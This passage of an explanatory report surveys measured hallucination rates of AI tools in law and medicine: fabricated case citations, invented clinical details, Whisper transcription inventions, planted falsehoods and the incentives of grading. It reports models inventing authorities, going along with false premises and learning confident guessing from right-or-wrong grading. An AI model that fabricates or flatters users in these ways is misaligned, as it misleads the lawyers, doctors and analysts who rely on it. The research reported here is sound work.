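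One of Westlaw's design choices may have made its errors harder to catch. The researchers noticed statements that came from overruled cases but had no citation. They suspect that the tool added citations after writing the text and left out any case that Westlaw's own system had flagged as bad law. If so, users saw neither a warning nor a case to look up for the statements most likely to be false.

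### The vendors' objections

After the test, LexisNexis released a "second generation" of its tool and stood by its narrow promise, writing that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". Magesh and colleagues accept that their results don't cover the new version, but reply that a link to a real document can make a false answer look reliable. They also mention a 2024 report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases decided in 2025, which suggests that even the narrow promise didn't always hold.

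The researchers' dispute with Thomson Reuters was about access to Westlaw's tool, which the company refused them three times. Their first published results therefore covered only Practical Law. That was hardly a fair sample of the company's work, because Practical Law searches only articles written by in-house lawyers and can't consult cases and statutes directly. This limitation explains most of its incomplete answers. The researchers note that Thomson Reuters nevertheless advertised the Practical Law database for general legal research. After the results were published, the company gave them access to Westlaw's tool, and its hallucination rate was nearly twice as high as Practical Law's.

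A more general complaint is that the questions were harder than everyday ones. The researchers reply that lawyers need research most when the law is unsettled, and they urge the vendors to disclose what kinds of questions their customers ask.

The researchers kept a random half of the questions unpublished so that someone can repeat the test on later tools that have not been trained on those questions.

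### Tests since 2024

A randomised trial with law students suggests that newer tools were doing better within a year. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) had students complete six legal tasks with a retrieval tool called Vincent AI, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or with no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, while o1-preview introduced some more. The trial measured what students handed in after they could correct the tool's output, so its results can't be compared directly with the 17% and 33% for raw answers. It also shows that people working without AI misstate the law, which a comparison with zero errors leaves out.

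Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) also compares AI tools with lawyers. The company, which evaluates AI systems, gave 200 US legal research questions to three legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers. Half of each score depended on accuracy, meaning that the answer was correct and had no incorrect elements. The four AI products scored within four points of each other, according to LawSites' *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Alexi was accurate on 80% of the questions and the lawyers on 71%, according to the company's press release on Business Wire.

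An accuracy of 80% means that one answer in five had some fault. This is close to the one in six that Magesh and colleagues found for Lexis+ AI, but the questions were different, and an inaccurate answer in the Vals test need not be a hallucination in the sense used here. Comparison with the lawyers' result is more useful to a buyer. If lawyers fall short on 29% of such questions, a tool that falls short on 20% may be an improvement, provided its errors are no harder to notice. With 200 questions, the nine-point gap is only about twice its standard error, and the four-point gap between the AI products could easily be chance.

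The choice of products also limits the result. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders are missing. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. If vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published scores will tend to make the industry look better than it is.

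There is little data on the tools sold in 2026 to replace the 2024 figures. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gives 17 to 33% as the rate for legal research systems with retrieval, two years and several model generations after the test. Fan and colleagues included legal questions in their 2026 test, but they tested general-purpose models with web search rather than legal products. Restricted access and the cost of expert grading slowed Magesh and colleagues, and presumably discourage other researchers too.

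### What court incidents show

Many people know about legal hallucinations from court cases, especially *Mata v. Avianca*. A passenger had sued the airline Avianca over an injury, and his lawyers used ChatGPT to find precedents against the airline's motion to dismiss. Their brief, filed in Manhattan, cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. On 22 June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to each judge named on an invented opinion. He wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). He punished the lawyers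 mainly for failing to correct the record after being warned.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, has collected court cases involving AI hallucinations since April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had found 2,334 by 23 November 2026. His list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed. He does not try to track every fake citation. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted 1,492 American cases on the list by October, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

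These numbers can't be turned into a hallucination rate. The number of cases in the database, C, is roughly a product of five quantities:

C = F × u × h × m × d

The number of cases in the database, C, is the product F × u × h × m × d, where F is the number of court filings, u is the share that people prepare with AI, h is the share of those in which the AI hallucinates, m is the chance that the person filing misses the hallucination, and d is the chance that somebody notices it and the court writes about it. Only C is known with any confidence. Suppose there are a million AI-assisted filings and d is 20%. If h is 10% and m is 5%, the database will contain 1,000 cases. It will also contain 1,000 if h is 1% and m is 50%, so the same count is consistent with hallucination rates that differ tenfold.

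Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) compares about 955 documented hallucinations with roughly 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023, or about one in 42,000. This ratio describes how often courts have had to deal with the problem, not how often models hallucinate, because most of those cases may have involved no AI and nobody knows how many hallucinations went unnoticed in the rest. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

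Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Vaquill counted 4 American cases involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The models were improving over this period, so the rise probably reflects wider use and more suspicious judges. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

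The quarterly count has recently started to fall. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November, and he mostly credits better models and tools. He may be right, but delays in adding cases could explain part of the fall. The four figures total 1,390, so if he sorts cases by date of decision, the other 944 of his 2,334 cases were decided before 2026. At the end of December 2025 his database held only 712, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). About a quarter of the older cases were therefore added after 2025 ended. Late additions on that scale could erase the drop between the second and third quarters.

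The incidents are better evidence about kinds of error and about how checks fail. Vaquill reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court, dealing with a lawyer who had used Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Another appeals court observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law, according to Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*. That fits what Magesh and colleagues found in the research tools. The database probably undercounts such errors, because anyone can discover an invented case by looking it up, but a misread ruling is found only if an opponent or a judge reads the opinion.

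## Invented clinical facts: the medical measurements

Opposing lawyers check legal briefs for invented cases, but nobody has that role for a patient's notes, so the medical figures come almost entirely from tests that researchers set up. The measured hallucination rates run from about 1% to more than 80%, and the task explains much of the spread. A model that turns a conversation into a note has the facts in its prompt, while a model asked to name ten papers on a rare kind of stroke may have only its training to go on. Rates also vary a good deal within a task. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites rates from 1.47% to 61.6% for summaries alone.

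Many of the best-known tests used models from 2023 and 2024, which vendors have since replaced. The rates are therefore out of date, but the same kinds of error still appear in tests from 2026.

### Notes and summaries

The 1.47% figure comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had the June 2023 version of GPT-4 write clinical notes from transcripts of mock consultations with a family doctor. They ran 18 experiments of 25 notes each, changing the instructions or the workflow between experiments. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. A sentence counted as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it.

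The doctors also searched the transcripts for omissions, which are relevant details that the note leaves out. An omission is not a hallucination, because it states nothing false, but leaving out a drug allergy can do as much harm as inventing a prescription. Omissions are also harder to notice, because a reader can check a doubtful sentence against the transcript, but nothing in the note signals an omission, so she has to read the whole transcript to find one.

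Asgari and colleagues called an error major if leaving it uncorrected could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The last column of the table shows their totals divided by the number of notes, 450.

| Error | Number | Rate per sentence | Average per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated sentences | 191 | 1.47% of note sentences | 0.42 |
| Major hallucinations | 84 | 0.65% of note sentences | 0.19 |
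| Omitted sentences | 1,712 | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 3.8 |
| Major omissions | 286 | 0.58% of transcript sentences | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues stress that hallucinations were more likely to be major than omissions were (44% against 17%). But omissions were so common that major omissions still outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. The 3.45% omission rate also understates the share of relevant content the model left out, because its denominator is every sentence of the transcript, including greetings and small talk that belong in no note.

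The average note had 29 sentences, and one sentence in 68 contained a hallucination. If errors were independent, about 35% of notes would contain at least one hallucination and 17% a major one. The share with at least one can't exceed 36%, because 54 of the 191 hallucinations came from a single batch of 25 notes. A doctor who signs 25 notes a day would have to find four or five major hallucinations among them.

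That is an average over good and bad set-ups, and no clinic would use the worst of them. The batch with 54 hallucinations came from a workflow in which GPT-4 first broke the transcript into a list of facts and then wrote the note from the list. The extra step was meant to make the notes more precise, but the notes had 25 major hallucinations, against 4 with an ordinary structured prompt. The two best prompts produced 1 and 2 major hallucinations in 25 notes, and one of them produced no major omissions. These results are encouraging, but the researchers refined the prompts on the same small collection of mock consultations that they used for scoring, and zero major omissions in 25 notes is compatible with a true rate of up to 13%. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, which develops software for writing such notes.

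Doctors make these errors too. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study by Moramarco and colleagues, which found an average of one error and four omissions per note when people wrote notes from mock consultations in the same collection. GPT-4's averages of 0.42 and 3.8 are lower, but different reviewers counted them under different rules. One of the 18 experiments allows a fairer comparison, because reviewers applied the same rules to notes written by clinicians. Those notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's and fewer omissions. On this evidence, a 2023 model invented things about as often as doctors did and omitted somewhat more.

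Other comparisons of models with doctors have had mixed results. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, Van Veen and colleagues found models' summaries of radiology reports and clinical records as good as medical experts' in 45% of cases and better in 36%. Emergency doctors did better than a model in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, a 2024 study of the notes they write for the team that takes over a patient. Reviewers gave the doctors' notes an average of 4.90 out of 5 for correctness and the model's 4.52. The doctors' notes got full marks in 91% of the ratings and the model's in 65%.

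Small models can do much worse. The ones in *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* (2025) had hallucination rates of 23 to 25% when summarising reports of operations to remove a clot from the brain. Nearly half of the hallucinations put a blood vessel on the wrong side. A reader without the original report could hardly detect such an error, because either side is plausible.

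Reviewers may also disagree about what the errors are. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, asked seven people with medical degrees or similar expertise to check five models' answers about 20 published hospital cases. The hallucination rate for putting events in order was 24.6% for GPT-4o and 0.25% for OpenAI's o1. The reviewers' labels for the type of hallucination overlapped by only 0.27 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical labels. One timeline left out a gastric bypass that helped explain the patient's illness. One reviewer marked the missing operation as a hallucination, another objected to how the model had handled two earlier visits, and a third objected to findings listed under the wrong date. If some reviewers count omissions as hallucinations and others don't, the resulting rate mixes the two kinds of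 error.

### Transcripts of speech

In a clinic, software has to turn the conversation into text before a model can summarise it. Asgari and colleagues started from finished transcripts, so their rates exclude transcription errors.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, on interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of recordings into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and ran them through Whisper twice in the spring of 2023. In 187 segments, or 1.4%, Whisper added phrases or whole sentences that nobody spoke. This comes to about four inventions per hour of audio in each run.

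The rest of the text in these segments was often highly accurate, which makes the additions harder to spot. One speaker said someone had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat. Whisper transcribed this correctly, then added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". Elsewhere it invented a relative, or an instruction to visit the website of FEMA, the US disaster agency. Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the hallucinated transcriptions harmful because they contained violence, false claims about people or a false appearance of authority.

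The 1.4% figure is probably too low. The researchers checked only segments whose transcription changed between the two runs, so they missed any invented text that Whisper repeated word for word in both runs. The rate was higher for speakers with aphasia (1.7%) than for speakers without it (1.2%), and hallucinations were more likely in segments with longer stretches without speech. The researchers suspect that Whisper treats background noise as the start of something to transcribe.

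OpenAI improved the model later that year. When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 segments in December 2023, only 12 still produced hallucinations. They found none in the same segments with services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. The comparison does not justify that conclusion, and it favored the other companies, because the researchers had picked the segments on which Whisper failed. It could not reveal recordings on which only a competitor would fail.

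When a recording contains no speech, any text that a speech model produces is a hallucination. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Barański and colleagues in which Whisper large-v3, a later version, produced text for 40.3% of such clips. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four speech models from other developers produced text for 25 to 35% of noise recordings, while a model trained to recognise uncertain signals did so for 4.5%. Whisper's errors can also spread to other speech models, since developers have trained some of them on its transcripts, as *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out. An intercepted radio channel with long silences and static probably resembles these clips more than an interview, and a model that summarises the transcript cannot check the audio to find out whether anyone was speaking.

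### References to medical papers

Requests for references are the closest medical counterpart to the questions Dahl and colleagues asked about court cases. In *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024) asked the two chatbots to reproduce the work of published systematic reviews, which try to find every relevant study on a question. The lists of papers that human reviewers had already compiled served as the answer key.

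Walters and Wilder checked 636 references in 84 literature reviews that ChatGPT had written. According to *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, they found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's did not exist. Of GPT-4's real references, 24% contained errors.

Newer models still invent references. In a 2026 study of citations on intensive care for brain injuries and strokes, *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, two reviewers checked 300 references from GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4. Of these, 28.3% matched no existing publication, and 55.0% contained some inaccuracy, counting the invented ones. The reviewers agreed on 95% of the references, far more than the doctors who labelled Kim and colleagues' cases, because it is easy to look up whether a paper exists, as it is with a court case. The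 28.3% does not show that models have got worse since GPT-4, because the subject was narrower and the figure pools three models.

Access to a real index seems to matter a great deal. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (2026), every chat tool returned invented references except OpenEvidence, a medical tool that may search collections of papers directly. The others were still of some use. Claude found 21 relevant papers that no other tool retrieved, compared with 31 for PubMed, the standard medical index. A researcher who looks up every reference loses some time to the false ones but may find papers she would have missed.

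### Medical questions

Hallucination rates for ordinary medical questions mostly fall between those for summaries and those for references. *Microsoft Bing outperforms five other generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, an early test on a Belgian medical licence examination, found hallucinations in 7% of the answers from GPT-4 and Bing and in 22% of those from Google's Bard. One question asked for the risk that a 40-year-old woman will have a child with Down syndrome. ChatGPT gave the correct figure but converted it wrongly, writing that the risk was "approximately 1 in 100 or 10%", and chose 10%.

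Tests from 2026 suggest that hallucination rates still depend heavily on the kind of question. In *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems*, two reviewers checked 432 answers to the kinds of questions patients ask about heart failure against the American treatment guideline. They found hallucinations in 40 answers, or 9%. DeepSeek had the lowest rate at 5.6%, and Perplexity, which searches the web, had the highest at 14.8%.

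Choosing an emergency treatment for a stroke was much harder. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026), models working alone had an average hallucination rate of 33.6% and an omission rate of 38.5%. When the researchers divided the reasoning among several cooperating models, the rates fell to 20.6% and 24.5%. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a 2026 review of 11 studies, found a similar pattern in dementia care, where models got their best ratings for educating patients and extracting facts from records, and their worst for diagnosis and treatment.

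Kim and colleagues also compared 11 models on seven tasks from the Med-HALT test. Three tasks test reasoning, such as recognising a nonsensical question or noticing that none of the offered answers is right. The other four test recall of the medical literature, for instance by giving a paper's index number and asking for its title. The median general-purpose model gave a hallucination-free response 76.6% of the time, and the median medical model 51.3%. Part of that gap may come from the medical models' size and age, since several were small adaptations of Meta's early Llama models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 87.6% when asked directly and over 97% when told to reason step by step. The recall tasks have little to do with practice, where a doctor would look up a paper's number rather than ask a model to remember it.

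The same study included a survey in which 91.8% of 70 respondents had encountered medical hallucinations and 84.7% thought these could harm patients. Kim and colleagues describe it as a survey of clinicians, but only 23 of the 75 participants were physicians, and the largest group was medical researchers. The 91.8% figure is also not evidence of a high error rate. Someone who has asked 250 questions of a model that is wrong 1% of the time has a 92% chance of having seen at least one error.

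### Questions with a planted falsehood

The highest rates come from *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025). The team wrote 300 short patient cases, which physicians checked, and put one invented detail into each. The detail could be a laboratory test ("serum neurostatin"), a symptom (the "cardiac spiral sign") or a disease. A model hallucinated if it treated the detail as real.

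The six models did so in 50 to 82% of their answers. Medical Economics (2025) gives the worst model's rate as 82.7%. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* quotes one answer that described the fictitious "Helkand Disease" as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhoea and poor absorption of food. When the researchers added a one-line warning to the prompt, the average rate over all six models fell from 66% to 44%, and the rate for the best one, GPT-4o, fell from 53% to 23%.

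A one-sentence instruction removed more than half of GPT-4o's hallucinations, but the test can't show whether it also made the model reject real terms. Every case contained an invented detail, so a model could score well by rejecting any unfamiliar term, much as Llama 2 did in the legal test. A doctor needs a model that questions the invented "serum neurostatin" but still accepts a real test that few people have heard of.

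GPT-4o dates from May 2024, so these rates are also out of date. *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation*, a much larger test that the same hospital group published in February 2026, covered 20 models and more than 3.4 million runs. The material included real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation added, health myths from Reddit and simulated cases. The researchers presented each item in neutral wording and in several persuasive styles. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, they concluded that current safeguards don't reliably separate fact from fabrication when a false claim appears in familiar clinical or social-media language. The altered discharge notes are closest to an analyst's work, since she too would give a model a mostly accurate document with something false in it.

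### Newer models and doctors

The most favourable evidence for newer models comes from a developer, OpenAI. It tests its models on HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, and scores the answers against criteria that physicians wrote. GPT-4o scored 32%, and GPT-5 scored 67% in its slower reasoning mode. On a harder subset, they scored 0% and 46%. Answers lose points for leaving out important advice as well as for stating something wrong. The scores therefore combine hallucination, omission and other faults, and a score of 67% does not mean that a third of the answers were false.

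Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) built a successor, HealthBench Professional, around clinicians' tasks. They favoured difficult cases, and in about a third of the examples physicians were deliberately trying to make the models fail. They also had doctors answer every task in their own specialty, with unlimited time and web access. GPT-5.4, running in a product called ChatGPT for Clinicians, scored higher than the doctors and every other model tested. Few other medical studies give the human participants such good conditions, and the result is strong evidence against the idea that a current model must be less reliable than a specialist. However, the benchmark measures the overall quality of written answers, and a model that gives better answers on average can still invent facts more often. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*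 reports that OpenAI released the benchmark together with the product, so the company had a commercial interest in the result.

Much of the research has not tested models in clinical use. None of the 11 dementia studies in the Alzheimer's review followed a model in prospective clinical use, and only two counted hallucinations. One of those two found no invented answers to 60 questions from carers, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 6%. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries. Two of those studies tested a model on data from other institutions, and one analysed the risk to patients. A hospital can therefore seldom learn from a published test how often its own tool will be wrong, even though it has charts and doctors to check the tool against.

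### Why summaries score low and planted falsehoods score high

GPT-4 hallucinated in 1.47% of its sentences when it wrote notes, while the models in Omar and colleagues' test hallucinated in 66% of their answers. Some of this gap exists because one rate counts sentences and the other counts answers. GPT-4's rate per note could have been as high as 36%, and an answer about a patient case is more like a note than a sentence.

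The mix of inputs differed as well. Let q be the share of inputs that contain a false detail, a the hallucination rate on those inputs, and b the rate on the rest. The overall rate is then

q × a + (1 − q) × b

Asgari and colleagues used consultations without planted errors, so they measured something close to b, the hallucination rate when the input contains no false detail. Omar and colleagues planted a false detail in every case, setting q to 1, and measured a, the rate at which such details lead to hallucinations. Both numbers can be right for the same model. If a is 53%, as it was for GPT-4o without the warning, and one chart in a hundred contains a false detail, these details lead to hallucinations in only about 0.5% of all answers. If one chart in five contains one, the figure is more than 10%. Similarly, Whisper invented text in about 1% of segments that contained speech and in 40%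 of clips that didn't. A hospital could estimate q by auditing its charts, but in an intelligence file q depends partly on an adversary who wants it to be high.

The two teams would also score some answers differently. If a patient mentioned a fictitious "serum neurostatin" test, Asgari and colleagues would mark a note correct for recording it, because the transcript supported it, while Omar and colleagues would call an answer a hallucination if it treated the test as real.

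## What raises and lowers the rate

Published hallucination rates in law and medicine range from about 1% to nearly 100%, and differences in measurement explain only part of that range. The rest comes from the models, the material they work on and the questions people ask. An intelligence agency can replace its model but not its intercepts, so it needs to know which causes of hallucination a better model would remove.

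### Rare facts

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to both stages of a language model's training. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate a very large body of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers reward it for answers that people or tests rate highly.

Kalai and colleagues' argument about pretraining concerns arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from regularities in the text, but nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other facts. If the birthday was not in the training text, the model can only guess or abstain. Alan Turing estimated how much is missing from a sample by taking the share of observations that occur exactly once, which Kalai and colleagues call the singleton rate.

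Suppose the training text contains ten statements of birthdays. Five give Albert Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and two obscure chemists get one each. The chemists' statements are singletons, so the singleton rate is 20%. By Turing's estimate, about one in five further birthday statements would concern somebody who is not yet in the text. A base model that imitates the text will state a date for these people too, and it will be right about once in 365 tries, so it will get roughly 20% of further birthday statements wrong. The model may have memorised the chemists' own birthdays. Their singletons are used only to estimate how often people missing from the text will come up.

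The theorem itself is more cautious. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday) and N is the number of training statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to its more confident answers and the share of such answers in the distribution it learned from. With ten statements, the third term is larger than 15, so the formula gives no useful minimum and the example only illustrates the idea. If δ is zero and the singleton rate stays at 20%, the guaranteed minimum is about 8% for a million statements and 18% for 100 million.

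The proof assumes that every training statement is true, that each question has one right answer that follows no pattern, and that topics are as common in users' questions as in the training text. Real training text contains falsehoods, and real questions differ from it, both of which should raise the rate. The proof also assumes that δ is small, which is the assumption developers can avoid. Pretraining tends to make δ small, but post-training need not keep it small. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. An earlier version of the theorem, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not allow for abstention.

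This seems to contradict a well-known proof that hallucination is inevitable for every language model, mostly because the proof defines hallucination differently. In the proof, as set out in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025), any output that differs from the single correct one is a hallucination, including "I don't know". Under the definition used here, an abstention is not a hallucination, and a model can avoid false answers by answering fewer questions.

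Developers rarely publish their training text, so outsiders cannot calculate a commercial model's singleton rate, but they can check whether models do worse on subjects that people write about less. Dahl and colleagues found this with obscure court cases. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* describes a 2025 study, *Place Matters*, that gave three models from 2024 the same legal scenarios and changed only the location. The hallucination rate was 45% for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney, and it reached 100% for some local statutes. Models can also get recent changes wrong. In a law exam, OpenAI's o3 model applied the *Chevron* doctrine, a rule about deferring to government agencies. The Supreme Court had overruled the doctrine in June 2024, a month after the model's training data ended. A call sign that came into use last week is both rare and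 recent, so no commercial model can have learned it in training.

### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it lacks a fact, but most tests reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Even a guess with a one-in-365 chance of being right then scores higher on average than "I don't know", so a model that maximises its score never abstains.

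If a wrong answer loses k points, an answer with probability p of being right scores p − k(1 − p) on average. This is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make a model answer only when its chance of being right exceeds some threshold t, the penalty should therefore be t/(1 − t). The table applies this to an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for answering | Better choice |
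|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. They want test builders to state a confidence threshold in the instructions, so that the same model can answer more or less readily as the task requires. For a 75% threshold, they list a penalty of 2 for a wrong answer, but their formula gives 3.

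OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article that accompanied the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini higher, but a penalty of 0.05 points per wrong answer would reverse the order. With a penalty of one point, both models would score below zero, worse than if they had abstained on every question. The comparison does not prove that grading caused the difference, because OpenAI presumably changed much else between the two models.

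Asking for caution in the prompt is not enough to stop models from guessing. Jackson and colleagues gave 36 models a cautious instruction on *AA-Omniscience*, but 35 of them still attempted at least 65% of the questions, and none got more than 39% right. The main score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so a model can expect to gain by answering only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth.

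An agency that considers a false report nine times as harmful as a correct one is valuable could instruct the model in its prompt to answer only when it is more than 90% confident. It is not known whether a given model would follow that instruction. Kalai and colleagues suggest checking by running the same questions at several confidence thresholds and comparing the accuracy and error rates, which requires questions with known answers.

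### Pressure to be definite

People who rate answers during post-training tend to prefer confident and detailed ones. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that if the reward favours length and confidence over accuracy, the model learns to produce detailed fabrications. There is some evidence of this for GPT-4. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI charts showing that its confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and less closely afterwards. That may help explain why Dahl and colleagues found GPT-4 so overconfident about court cases.

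A question can add to this pressure by requiring a more precise answer than the model can reliably give. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday as a day and month, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. "Sometime in autumn" would have been correct, but the format did not allow it. A reporting template with compulsory fields for unit, place and time may put the same pressure on an analyst's language model.

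### Longer answers

An answer with more statements has more chances to contain a false one. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the 2025 release of GPT-5, gives error rates per claim and per answer for models that could search the web.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
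| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

GPT-4o and o3 were about equally accurate per claim, but o3 made roughly one more claim per answer, and slightly more of its answers contained a major error. More claims give an answer more chances to be wrong, so the difference is in the expected direction, though it is small and could have other causes. GPT-5-thinking made nearly as many claims per answer as GPT-4o, counting incorrect ones, but far fewer of its answers contained a major error, so accuracy per claim mattered more here than the number of claims.

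Length matters more when the task requires many separate facts. According to LLRX, accuracy in the Vals AI test of legal research fell by 14 points on questions that required a survey of the law in all 50 American states. Some of those states are small and have little published law, so rare facts probably account for part of the drop. A summary of a night's intercepts also has to get many facts right, including some about people or units that appear only once.

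### False premises

A language model tends to accept a false premise in a question because agreement is the most natural continuation. If a user asks why a judge dissented when the judge did not, most text that could follow gives a reason rather than denying the dissent. Post-training can strengthen this tendency, which researchers call sycophancy, when raters prefer answers that go along with the user.

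In a 2025 test described by LLRX, Anna Guo and Arthur Souza Rodrigues asked tools leading questions that assumed obligations the contracts did not contain. Most of the general tools answered as if the obligations existed, and only specialised tools detected that they were missing. In the medical test with planted details, a one-line warning cut the rate considerably, so much of this effect depends on what the model is instructed to check for. Yet the legal research tools in the study by Magesh and colleagues did better on false premises than on any other kind of question. Obvious falsehoods are presumably easier to reject than plausible ones, and an adversary who plants information will choose plausible falsehoods.

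### Three ways for retrieval to fail

Retrieval supplies rare and recent facts that the model never learned. It can fail when the search returns nothing useful or returns the wrong document, or when the model misreads the right one.

When the search finds nothing, the model must again either guess or abstain. Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing in this case, as it does without retrieval. When Guo and Souza Rodrigues gave tools contracts with the liability cap blacked out, the tools made up a figure instead of reporting that it was missing. Documents are harder to find in a conversation, because a follow-up such as "does that apply to him too?" contains few words to search for. In LexRAG, a test of multi-turn legal consultations, the best system retrieved only 33% of the relevant material, according to LLRX.

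A search can return the wrong document when two things have similar names or when the model misinterprets the request. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model needs some knowledge of a field to search it well, since it must interpret a question's acronyms and context to write a sensible query. Military text contains many acronyms with several meanings, so a model with little background knowledge may search for the wrong unit and then summarise the results accurately.

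A model can misread its sources even when the search has found the right ones, and this was the main problem with Westlaw's tool. It can also misread the prompt itself. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it gave two or three. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled the word out and reliably counted one.

The three failures combine in a simple sum. Let n, w and r be the shares of questions for which the search finds nothing, the wrong document and the right document, and let g, h and m be the hallucination rates in each case. The overall rate is

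n × g + w × h + r × m

A hypothetical tool's search finds no document for 10% of questions, the wrong document for 10% and the right one for 80%. If the tool hallucinates on 50% of the first group, 80% of the second and 5% of the third, its overall rate is 5% + 8% + 4% = 17%. A model that misread only 1% of the right documents would lower this to about 14%. If the model also abstained more, guessing on 10% of the questions with no document instead of 50%, the rate would fall to about 10%. Most of the remaining hallucinations would come from wrong documents.

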